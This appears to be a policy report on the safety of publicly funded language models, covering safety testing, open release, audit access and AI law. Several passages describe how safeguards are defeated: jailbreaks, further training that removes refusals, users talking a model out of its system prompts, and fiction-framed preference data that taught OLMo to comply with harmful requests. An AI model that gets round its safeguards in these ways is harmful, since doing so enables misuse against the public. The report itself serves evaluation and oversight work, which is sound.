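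Anyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 from the official page must share an email address and accept an acceptable use policy, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's model page, *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The addresses let the developers send updates to people who deploy the model, but not see how those people use it. The licence also allows anyone who downloads the weights to pass them on to people who have never seen the policy.

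According to the page, the developers currently provide no output filter. They try to handle requests to delete personal data by filtering the training data for later versions, and they advise users to download new weights every six months. But Apertus 1.5 started from the first version's weights, so filtering its new training data couldn't directly remove what the model had already learned.

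## Other publicly funded models: what they promise and how they score

The Apertus team chose its own safety tests and judged the results itself, and the builders of other publicly funded models mostly do the same. Spain, Singapore and South Korea have put public money into language models, and each country has people who test models for safety. But in the published accounts of these projects, no model had to reach a safety score before release.

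| Project | Public support | Safety testing | Who tests | Score needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamandra (Spain) | Built at a public supercomputing centre | Bias, and harmful requests in three languages | The developers | None stated |
| SEA-LION v4.8 (Singapore) | Grant from the National Research Foundation | Recognising unsafe content in seven languages | The developers, who also run a public leaderboard | None stated |
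| National foundation model project (South Korea) | Chip time worth about 40 billion won per team for six months | A state institute tests models after release | The Korea AI Safety Institute | None |

Several other European models received public support as computing time. Tan and colleagues say grants from EuroHPC JU and national computing centres covered most of the training of Minerva, an Italian model, and of similar models for other languages. This split Europe's public computing into such small shares that none of these teams could train a frontier model. Newer projects therefore cover many languages at once, including OpenEuroLLM, a large EU-funded project.

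Funders could require testing as a condition of such grants, but a team with barely enough time to finish training would probably resent using any of it for tests. The funder would therefore have to pay for the tests separately.

### Salamandra: extensive tests and no pass mark

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which also publishes ALIA, trained Salamandra from scratch on text in 35 European languages. It released the weights under a licence that allows commercial use and described the models in *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). It trained the chat versions on examples of instructions and good answers. Unlike Apertus, they weren't trained further on scored answers, a stage where models often learn many of their refusals. The team calls this "a major limitation of this project".

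The team still tested how the chat model with 7 billion parameters handled harmful requests in English, Spanish and Catalan. It worked as follows:

1. The team drew 500 requests at random from each of three public collections.
2. Salamandra answered every request three times, since a model may refuse once and comply the next time.
3. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, sorted the requests by type of harm and judged whether each conversation was safe.

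This produced 4,500 conversations in each language. The share that Llama Guard classified as unsafe reached 86 percent for the worst categories, child sexual exploitation and defamation. It was between 40 and 60 percent for crime, self-harm and sexual content, and under 40 percent for hate speech and weapons of mass destruction.

Salamandra did about as well in Spanish as in English, or a little better. Cohere's Aya 23, a multilingual model of similar size, was generally more resistant, but its lead was smaller in Spanish. This is some evidence, though weak, that a developer who cares about a language can avoid the usual drop in safety outside English.

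The Catalan results are much harder to trust. Meta didn't train Llama Guard to moderate Catalan, and the team had to machine-translate the requests because nobody had written a suitable collection in Catalan. In two of the three collections, Llama Guard labelled between 40 and 60 percent of the requests as safe, but when the team read them, it found that several were plainly harmful. The team lacked the time and budget to have people check the verdicts properly. Large companies have little commercial reason to test their models in Catalan, so public money for human checkers would add more here than in English.

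The team also tested for social bias with questions that don't contain enough information to answer, typically about which of two people did something wrong. The right answer is "unknown", but in a version written for Spain, the 7B Salamandra chat model gave it only 7 percent of the time. Its wrong answers leaned towards stereotypes by 22 percentage points, compared with 6 points before it was trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy on questions that did contain the answer rose from 72 to 88 percent during that training, which seems to have made the model more useful but also more prejudiced when it had to guess.

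The centre deserves credit for publishing all this, since a company with a product to sell might have left out the 86 percent failure rate. But the team's account of the tests doesn't specify any result that would have stopped the release. A safety mandate would have required someone to set a maximum failure rate in advance, and it is hard to imagine anyone setting it near 86 percent for child sexual exploitation.

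### South Korea: a contest judged mainly on ability

South Korea has a separate public body whose job is to test AI models for danger, which Spain's project lacks. But South Korea doesn't use that body to decide which national model wins.

The government launched its national foundation model project in June 2025 with five teams. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, the goal is a model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones. The government eliminates teams in stages, and in the second evaluation, in August 2026, it awarded up to 100 points. An Se-jun (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, reports how the points were divided:

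- 25 for an index of tests run by Artificial Analysis, a private firm
- 15 for a benchmark from the National Information Society Agency, a state body
- 35 from experts
- 25 from users, including 10 from a panel of 185 members of the public

*독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) lists the nine tests that make up the index. They cover professional tasks, banking, coding, science, reasoning, factual accuracy and long documents. The accuracy test catches models that invent facts, which matters to anyone who asks a chatbot about medicine. None of the nine checks whether a model refuses a dangerous request. The experts and the state agency may have considered safety in their 50 points, but the ministry's briefing didn't break those points down.

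LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage lead the three teams that advanced (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Each team will get about 40 billion won of chip time over six months. The start-up Motif had the best score on the index, 47 against 37 for the next team, but was eliminated because it did worse on usability.

Only 4 points separated the best and worst of the four teams on the benchmarks, 2.4 with the experts and 5 with the users. A team that spent a month on refusals and lost a point or two on coding as a result would have taken a serious risk. The Apertus project skipped a safety stage to protect its mathematics score even though it had no such prize at stake. With gaps this small, a safety test worth even 5 points could have decided which teams stayed in, and every team would have prepared for it.

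After complaints that teams had tuned their models to the published tests, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation, and the ministry let the scores stand. This investigation was meant to protect the fairness of the contest, but the ministry could also ask an outside body to check the models for dangerous abilities.

#### The safety institute

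The Korea AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, is the obvious body to ask about the catastrophic risks that most public AI projects leave out. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives examples of risks that need national attention, including models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight.

The institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026. However, Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that South Korea had no procedure for verifying a model's safety before release, and that none of the national models had been checked this way. An evaluation after release can warn users, but it can't prevent the release of a dangerous model.

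MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) describes the country's first such evaluation, which tested Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. The government announced that Kanana had scored higher on safety than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, both more than a year old. Outscoring older models is a low standard, and it doesn't establish whether Kanana is safe enough for a hospital or a school to use.

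*'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026) reports that the institute kept most of its results private until June 2026, when it decided to publish them gradually. Publication would give the national teams some reason to prepare, because a bad result would embarrass them even without a formal penalty.

The government has good opportunities to do more in the third evaluation and in a separate programme for frontier AI. In August it hadn't yet settled the evaluation's method, and the vice minister said it would consult the three companies first. It plans to choose two finalists in February 2027. The frontier programme, worth 4.7 trillion won, should begin the following month, as Lee Gyu-lee reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). The institute's worries about weapons and human oversight are more pressing for a frontier model than for Kanana. The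 ministry could make a pre-release safety check part of the new programme's terms before any team has a finished model.

### Singapore's tests: recognising danger is different from refusing

AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds a family of models called SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. Its latest report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), credits the country's National Research Foundation with the funding. To make these models, AI Singapore takes open models from the American chip maker Nvidia and trains them further on regional languages, reasoning and code.

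This takes very little compute. The published training times and chip counts imply roughly 13,000 chip-hours for both new models, whereas Apertus used over 10 million. The drawback for safety is that Nvidia has already made many of the important choices. Tan and colleagues point out that developers make critical safety decisions when they select and filter the original training data, well before anyone else gets the weights.

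AI Singapore's staff also develop the test suite, SEA-HELM, that they use to evaluate the models. Its safety tests have grown slowly:

- In 2023, an earlier suite asked models to label social media posts as clean, abusive or hateful in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. *BHASA* (2023), by Leong and colleagues, argued that the words and subjects that cause offence differ between Western and Eastern countries.
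- In 2025, the first version of SEA-HELM added Filipino. *SEA-HELM* (2025), by Susanto and colleagues, called toxicity detection the first of many planned safety tasks.
- In 2026, the suite gained SEA-SafeguardBench, which asks whether a model can tell that a request or an answer is unsafe or culturally inappropriate. It now covers seven languages.

All of these measure recognition, but a model that correctly labels a request as dangerous could still answer it. Testing recognition is worthwhile anyway, partly because a model that is good at it can act as a filter for another model.

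The safety scores from September 2026 are mixed. AI Singapore scales them so that guessing earns about zero, and higher is better.

| Language | Nvidia 30B | SEA-LION 30B | Nvidia 120B | SEA-LION 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 32.8 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 54.4 | 46.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 27.3 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
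| Thai | 56.7 | 45.8 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 40.5 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

The large model's average rose from 28.5 to 40.2, mostly because of its gain in Tamil. The small model's average fell slightly, from 30.2 to 29.0, even though its overall score for all abilities rose from 46.9 to 51.6, so training that improves a model in a language doesn't automatically improve its ability to judge what is dangerous to say in that language.

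The small model's zero in Tamil is a particular problem because Tamil is one of Singapore's four official languages. A ministry that wanted a cheap chatbot for all citizens might well choose the small model, which would be no better than chance at spotting unsafe content in Tamil. AI Singapore published that result, but its report doesn't set a minimum score for any language.

### Public and company models on the same test

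The best direct comparison is in the technical report on Apertus, by EPFL and its partners. They tested 20 models on HarmBench, a set of requests covering eight kinds of harm, including cybercrime, harassment, misinformation, and chemical and biological weapons. The score is the percentage of these requests that a model fulfils, so lower is better.

The Apertus team sorted the models by how open they are. Sorting them by who paid gives a different picture:

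| Model | Type | All requests (%) | Plain requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | Publicly funded | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| EuroLLM-22B (preview) | Publicly funded | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Salamandra-7B | Publicly funded | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| Apertus-70B | Publicly funded | 31.9 | 10.3 |
| Minerva-7B | Publicly funded | 33.9 | 23.8 |
| Apertus-8B | Publicly funded | 35.2 | 16.2 |
| Teuken-7B | Publicly funded | 45.3 | 53.3 |
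| Qwen2.5-72B | Company (Alibaba) | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Company (Alibaba) | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Company (Alibaba) | 16.2 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Company (Meta) | 38.1 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Company (Meta) | 38.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Company (Google) | 42.2 | 25.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Company (Google) | 49.4 | 29.1 |

The most clearly publicly funded models are Salamandra, which a public centre built, and Minerva, which relied on public computing grants. Apertus had some private money from Swisscom. Tan and colleagues include EuroLLM and Teuken among Europe's efforts to make better use of public resources, but they don't say who paid for each part of the work.

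The publicly funded models fulfil between 6 and 45 percent of the harmful requests, and the company models between 11 and 49 percent. These ranges overlap almost completely, so public funding is a very poor predictor of whether a model refuses such requests.

The public models have a slightly better (lower) average than the company models, at 25 percent against 30 percent, but this depends on which projects the table includes. Removing EuroLLM raises the public average to 32 percent, which puts the companies ahead, while removing Qwen raises the company average to 42 percent.

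The developer seems to matter much more than the source of funding. Both Llama models score between 38 and 39 percent, although one has almost nine times as many parameters as the other. All three Qwen models score 16 percent or below, and both Gemma models score above 40. Models from the same developer tend to share training data, methods and the developer's judgment about how much refusing is too much. In effect, the table compares five public projects with three companies, which is far too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

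#### What the total conceals

The overall score combines plain requests with jailbreaks. The published figures imply that plain requests make up only about a sixth of it, so the ranking mostly reflects resistance to jailbreaks. The Apertus team deliberately didn't try to improve jailbreak resistance, for reasons that apply to any model whose weights are public. On plain requests, Apertus-70B scores as well as the best company model in the table.

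Which column matters more depends on who is using the model. A teacher choosing a chatbot for 12-year-olds should probably look first at the results for plain requests, although some children that age are good at finding jailbreaks. An operator of a public chatbot would need to consider both columns.

Teuken is unusual because it fulfils more plain requests than disguised ones. The most likely explanation is that it has learned to refuse few requests and is confused by the disguised versions, which tend to be longer and odder. A model that misunderstands a request doesn't fulfil it, so a weak model can look cautious on this test. Most of the public models in the table are small, so their scores may make them look more cautious than they are.

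#### Why the comparison can't settle the question

These results don't rule out an effect of public funding on safety. The comparison uses one English-language benchmark, while most of the public projects exist to serve other languages. It also leaves out the closed models that most people use, such as ChatGPT and Claude. The versions tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their successors, including Apertus 1.5, could rank differently.

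Results can vary widely between tests. Salamandra fulfils 14.5 percent of HarmBench's requests, yet in its developers' own tests the rate was above 40 percent for many subjects. The tests used different requests and different methods of judging the answers, and an average over all subjects hides the worst ones. A funder who wrote "the model must pass a safety test" into a contract would leave the developer free to choose the easiest test.

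The Apertus team's other results also show that Singapore's recognition scores can't replace a test of refusal. The team ran ToxiGen, which asks models to identify subtly hateful statements and on which guessing would be right about half the time. EuroLLM-9B, which refuses well and was the best public model on HarmBench, was right only 51.5 percent of the time, while Gemma-3-27B, which refuses little and was the worst company model there, was right 86.3 percent of the time.

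HarmBench includes requests about biological and chemical weapons, but it records only whether a model attempts to fulfil them, not whether the answer would help a real attacker. It therefore doesn't measure catastrophic risk either. A model that refuses 94 percent of requests but can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious could be far more dangerous than one that answers every request but offers no more than a school textbook. Testing for this risk requires specialists who can judge the answers, such as those a national safety institute could employ.

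The larger problem is that the table compares models by funding source, while the argument for safety mandates is about the conditions attached to funding. Testing that argument would require comparing publicly funded models whose funders required a safety result with those whose funders didn't. South Korea could provide the first group if it added a safety score to its next evaluation.

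## Open release and audit access as safety measures

Many public AI proposals would give projects public money on the single condition that the results be open. Schneier and Sanders want a "fully open" model for Canada, and Sieker and colleagues would make openness a condition of public computing time. Proponents hope that letting anyone inspect a project will make official inspection unnecessary.

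Models described as "open" differ in what they publish. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) divides a model into its weights, its training data and its pipeline, meaning the code and settings used to produce the weights from the data. It lists Apertus 1.5, France's Lucie-7B and Japan's LLM-jp as publishing all three. Spain's ALIA, which Sieker and colleagues put at the top of their scale of publicness, publishes its weights and pipeline but not its data.

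A funder that asks only for "open source" may not get the training data. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, the Open Source Initiative's definition accepts "sufficiently detailed information" about the data instead.

### What an outsider can check

| What the developer provides | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
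| A chat service only | Answers to test questions | Which model is answering, and whether it will change tomorrow |
| Weights | The model's internal workings, and its behaviour once its safeguards are gone | What it learned from |
| Weights, data and code | Whether the data contains test questions, personal details or dangerous material | That the developer really used this data and code |
| All of these, plus saved intermediate versions | When in training a behaviour appeared | The same, though rerunning part of the training reduces the doubt |

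Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has shown how much the last two rows add, using the Allen Institute's fully open model, OLMo. Late in training, developers often train a model to prefer one of two answers to the same request. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compared versions of OLMo 2 saved before and after this stage, using 120 prompts and 100 answers to each. The share of harmful answers rose sharply after the preference training, but only when the prompt contained a distractor. With only the final weights, the researchers could have found the fault but not the stage that caused it.

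To find the responsible examples, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) examined Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3, for concepts that separated preferred answers from rejected ones. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* explains that in some of Dolci's roughly 260,000 pairs, the request presented something harmful as fiction, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. The model learned to comply with such requests. Before this training, it refused to explain an illegal gun modification for a supposed thriller, and afterwards it tried to help. When the team corrected for these examples, the model kept its refusals and had a similar gain in general performance.

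The search also found a fault that auditors would be unlikely to test for. The Allen Institute, now called Ai2, reports that the training made OLMo more likely to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish (Ai2, 2026).

Goodfire sells the tool it used, so it has a reason to present the results well, but it admits that it could only partly stop the model from inventing web links or flattering people who asked nonsensical physics questions. OLMo is an awkward example for advocates of public AI because, as *Rewiring Democracy Now* points out, Ai2 gets its computing power from Google and Nvidia and isn't under public control. Ai2, a private charity, made this investigation possible, but outsiders couldn't repeat it on ALIA without the data.

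Even with full openness, a dishonest developer could publish clean data and release a model trained on something else. Anyone can rebuild an ordinary open-source program from its code and compare the result with the published version, bit by bit, but Zingg and colleagues say there is no practical equivalent for large language models. Retraining costs too much, and the same data and code produce slightly different weights each time.

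One possible remedy is to train inside secure hardware that signs a record of the data, code and weights. So far this works only for small models and for further training of existing ones, and it requires people to trust the chip maker instead. A public supercomputing centre could do a cruder version by keeping its own records of what ran on its machines. Those records would be more convincing if the centre weren't also a partner in developing the model, as Switzerland's is with Apertus.

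The comparison with software also fails after someone finds a fault, because openness does more to help people find faults in a model than to fix them. People install software security updates because the flaws endanger them, but a jailbreak mostly endangers others, and someone using one to get help with a weapon has no reason to install the fix. Developers also can't easily produce a reliable fix without retraining the model.

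### Weights that nobody can recall

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this rollback with the case of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. People download it over 3 million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to withdraw those copies.

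Anyone who has the weights can also switch off outside filters and train the model further until it stops refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users won't have the skill or incentive to do this, but highly motivated people are a concern. The skill of the average user may not matter much, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the danger.

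Further training on harmless text can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals. This matters especially for public models, because their builders want other people to adapt them. A local authority that trained Apertus on its own letters to improve the model's official German could make it less cautious and never notice.

Tan and colleagues blame the weaker safety of open models partly on a lack of steady funding. They add that many of these models are research artefacts that nobody prepared for everyday use. Public money could pay for that preparation, but developers can't recall a model once they have released it. Even safeguards designed to survive further training have repeatedly failed when other researchers attacked them.

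### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most promising response is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can restore knowledge that a model never had. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available. In recent studies, models trained on filtered data resisted later tampering far better than models that developers had tried to fix after training, and performed no worse on unrelated tasks.

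Filtering training data also takes little computing power. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, although it threw out many harmless documents. A public project could spare that much, and if its data and code were public, a funder could easily check whether the filtering had been done.

The results depend heavily on what the filter removes. Filtering seems to work for broad fields of technical knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons. It does much less to make a model permanently polite or inclined to refuse. Apertus's filters didn't cover dangerous biology, so they probably did little to make its safeguards harder to remove. Cybersecurity is hard to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

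Filtering may become less effective as public models improve. A more capable model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that slip through, and researchers don't know whether it could infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. It can also use documents that people give it. In one experiment, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when it had a suitable textbook or paper. Future public models will be better at using such documents, and many will be able to search the web.

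Openness also causes a problem for filtering. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that people who know how a filter works can write harmful material that gets past it. A project that publishes its whole pipeline reveals how its filter works.

### Guardrails on a public service

Another reply is that whoever runs an open model as a service can add guardrails, as Apertus's developers expect. Outside Switzerland, the main operator is the Public AI Inference Utility, which Joshua Tan maintains and which also offers Singapore's SEA-LION. Metagov, an American non-profit, runs the utility on computing power from partners such as Amazon's cloud business and the Swiss and Australian national computing centres. Public AI counted over 15,000 users in its first week, in September 2025.

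Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) compares the service to a water or electricity supplier and describes its models as "vetted", without explaining how anyone vetted them. The rules are in Public AI's *Terms and Privacy*:

- Users must be human and at least 18.
- They may not use the service to incite violence, sexualise minors, commit fraud, write malware, campaign politically or defeat a model's safeguards, among other things.
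- The operator may close any account for any reason. This rule appears under the heading "Enforcement and Appeals", but the section describes no way to appeal.
- The operator keeps technical logs for up to 90 days, and keeps data about safety and abuse for as long as it needs to.
- Vetted academics may receive raw copies of the database for non-commercial research, including work on AI safety. These copies may contain users' names, email addresses and conversations.
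- The service has had no formal security audit or certification.

These rules for users are sensible, but they allow the operator to act without requiring it to. Public AI can close the account of someone who is writing malware, but it doesn't promise to look for such people. The terms don't mention any filter on requests or answers, though one may be running. They don't specifically prohibit asking for help with biological or chemical weapons, although a separate clause bars use in settings, including weapons, where a failure could kill someone. Users who suffer harm can usually claim at most $100 or what they paid in the previous year, whichever is more.

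Sharing conversations brings two kinds of safety into conflict. Researchers can't study misuse without seeing what people ask, but many users would be surprised to learn that a stranger might read their chats with their names attached. Users can opt out by writing to the operator.

The service also has "national system prompts", standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Public AI wants communities to decide their content, and a community could use this control to ask for more caution. But the prompts are a weak safeguard because users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions, whereas a separate filter can still block the answer.

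Guardrails on a service could catch more ordinary misuse as public models grow. People can run a small model at home, but a very large one needs expensive machines, so most people would have to use a service. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But those groups can run the models themselves, without a service's guardrails, and could also do the most damage with them.

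### The protection of being behind

The simplest reply is that today's public models aren't good enough to be very dangerous. Tan and colleagues call the quality of Europe's recent public models "unremarkable" compared with families such as Qwen and DeepSeek, so someone who wants help with an attack would download one of those instead. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning and recommend only simplified testing and self-governance for models well below the frontier.

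This argument is good for now, but it will no longer hold if public AI catches up with the leading companies, which is the aim of both South Korea's national project and the CERN for AI plan. It also depends on companies continuing to release open models. Tan and colleagues want public money for open models partly because companies may stop releasing them. If that happened, a public model could become the best one an attacker could download, even if it had not improved.

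Public bodies could avoid some of this by publishing the weights last. Tse and colleagues propose holding back a model that crosses a danger threshold and releasing less worrying ones in stages. Their example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which security partners tested first. Z.AI then let more people use it through a service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A public developer could likewise offer a new model through the Inference Utility for a few months, when it could still withdraw the model if testers found a serious problem. Funders would have to accept a delay in openness, which shouldn't hinder researchers much.

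### Audit access in return for public money

The public can't examine the model during that delay, so somebody else has to. The audit access that Tan and colleagues suggest as a funding condition would let auditors do this. They refer to four "AI Assurance Levels" that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues devised for leading AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Each level adds to the access granted at the level below.

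| Level | Length | What the auditor may see | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment, or staff ignoring the written policy | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months or more | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use and decisions, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
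| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, and any system or decision the auditor asks about | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all the machines, and facilities inspected at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

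At level 1, the auditor mostly relies on the developer's claims. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. By level 3, auditors follow major decisions as the developer makes them, and someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. A level 4 audit should detect cheating even by a determined developer, and Brundage and colleagues envision using it for purposes such as checking a safety agreement between the United States and China.

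Tan and colleagues say that private audits mostly reach level 1, but that public AI could make levels 3 and 4 a "baseline expectation". They give three reasons: a funder can insist on access, the project can keep a labelled copy of each version, and one organisation can own the machines while another builds the model.

An auditor who suspects a company of hiding a training run has to rely largely on the company's own records. If a university trains its model at a national computing centre, the centre has separate records of what the university ran. A fully open project would also have already published its weights and training data, which is much of the technical access that level 3 requires. It wouldn't have published its internal messages or made its staff available for interview. An auditor of Apertus 1.5 could use them to find out who decided to release the 70B model without its charter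 training, and whether anyone objected.

But some of the tools needed to meet such a funding condition don't exist yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Cost is another obstacle, since the operations centre for the whole NAIRR programme gets only about $7 million a year.

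Levels 3 and 4 would also be excessive for most current public models. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and it would be strange to hold a Swiss university to a stricter standard than OpenAI. A funder could reasonably require level 1 now, and level 2 for any public model that approached the frontier.

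Level 1 would need adapting for open models, because an auditor who can use only an interface can't test what happens when someone alters the weights. Tse and colleagues say that audits of open-weight models need full access for this reason. Tests that alter the weights are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately training it to misbehave as a test before release.

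Audit access alone wouldn't prevent an unsafe release. A project could give auditors full access, receive an alarming report and still publish the weights. The funder would need to add a consequence, such as withholding the final grant payment until the auditor approved the release.

Tan and colleagues don't name any public funder that has imposed audit access as a condition, and Brundage and colleagues only recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules. An individual grant agreement could still contain such a condition. Some drafts of the American CREATE AI Act included a similar audit clause, but the House committee removed it.

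A funder also should not accept open weights in place of an audit, although the Airbus for AI plan would allow it. An open model needs the audit before release, because the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded the way it could correct a closed model after a bad audit.

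## Which AI safety laws reach public models and public compute

A public project whose funder sets no safety conditions may still have to follow general AI law. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act matter most for the projects described so far. All three use the amount of computation used to train a model to decide which developers face the strictest rules. Computation is measured in FLOPs, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

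| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, for general-purpose models | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Lighter duties | General-purpose models, roughly those above 10^23 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
| Heavier duties | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or any the Commission designates | Same models, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California |
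| Public bodies | Covered | No exemption, but coverage is unclear | Mostly outside the law |
| Open models | Excused from some lighter duties | No exemption | No exemption |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The EU's two levels of duty

According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The summary might help a novelist find out whether the model was trained on pirated books. None of these basic duties requires a test of whether the model gives dangerous advice, and a hospital couldn't learn that from the summary.

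The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. This part of the Act is a real safety mandate because the European Commission supervises developers and has been able to fine them since August 2026.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because its abilities are unusually advanced.

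Developers of open models don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, as long as the weights are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. They still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which is sensible because nobody can recall published weights.

The EU AI Act applies to publicly owned models as well as private ones. Its definition of a provider includes a "public authority, agency or other body", and it covers models that the provider gives away. A provider outside the EU has the same duties once it places a model on the EU market, so the two Swiss universities behind Apertus have to follow the Act even though Switzerland had no vote on it. The Act exempts models that exist only for scientific research, but Apertus doesn't qualify because its licence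 allows companies to build products with it.

### Apertus, at 67 percent of the EU threshold

EPFL and its partners estimate that the larger version of the first Apertus took about 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, gives a similar figure. The model's download page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, lists 15 trillion tokens, so the result is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

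The training compute reported by the Apertus team is 67 percent of the EU's threshold and about 7 percent of the threshold in California and New York. Apertus therefore has only the basic EU duties and none under the two state laws.

The Apertus 1.5 update brought the model closer to the EU's threshold because it continued the original model's training. Xu and colleagues report how many tokens each chip processed and how many operations it performed per second. Dividing operations by tokens, then multiplying by the total number of training tokens, gives about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the update's main training. Added to the compute used for the original, that makes roughly 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 78 percent of the threshold, not counting the later stages that taught the model to follow instructions.

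Two more updates of the same size would bring Apertus's cumulative training compute to about 10^25 FLOP. Public AI expects Apertus 2 within months, but if the team trains it from scratch, the count will restart at zero.

#### What the team had to publish

The model page for Apertus 1.5 links to documents for the AI Act and a "code of practice". Only some of this was compulsory.

| Step | Did the AI Act require it? | What the Apertus team did |
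|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | Yes | Filled in the Commission's template |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Summarised it in its own "Code of Practice" document |
| Technical documentation for regulators | No, because the model is open | Published a technical report anyway |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No, because the model is open | Published instructions and a list of limitations |
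| Representative in the EU | No, because the model is open | Named nobody |
| Signing the EU's Code of Practice | No, signing is voluntary for everyone | Did not sign |
| Safety tests before release | No, because the model is below the threshold | Ran them |

The compulsory summary is the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). It lists the main datasets and describes the filters for toxic text and opt-outs. The team reports using synthetic data but no users' conversations. The team wrote "N/A" in the field for models on which Apertus 1.5 depends, although it started from the first version's weights. The form doesn't cover whether a model can explain how to make a weapon.

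The EU's Code of Practice is a separate document that helps developers show they are following the Act. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Code's copyright chapter as a guide to demonstrating compliance with the duty to have a copyright policy. Another firm, Kennedys, says the same of the Code's standard form for technical documentation, which is also voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that the Code doesn't cover the training summary, so signing it would not have excused the team from writing one.

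In the summary, the team ticked "No" for having signed the EU's Code of Practice, though the "code of practice" on the model page could easily give the impression that it had. Not signing is a legitimate choice, and signing would have added little on safety because the Code's safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

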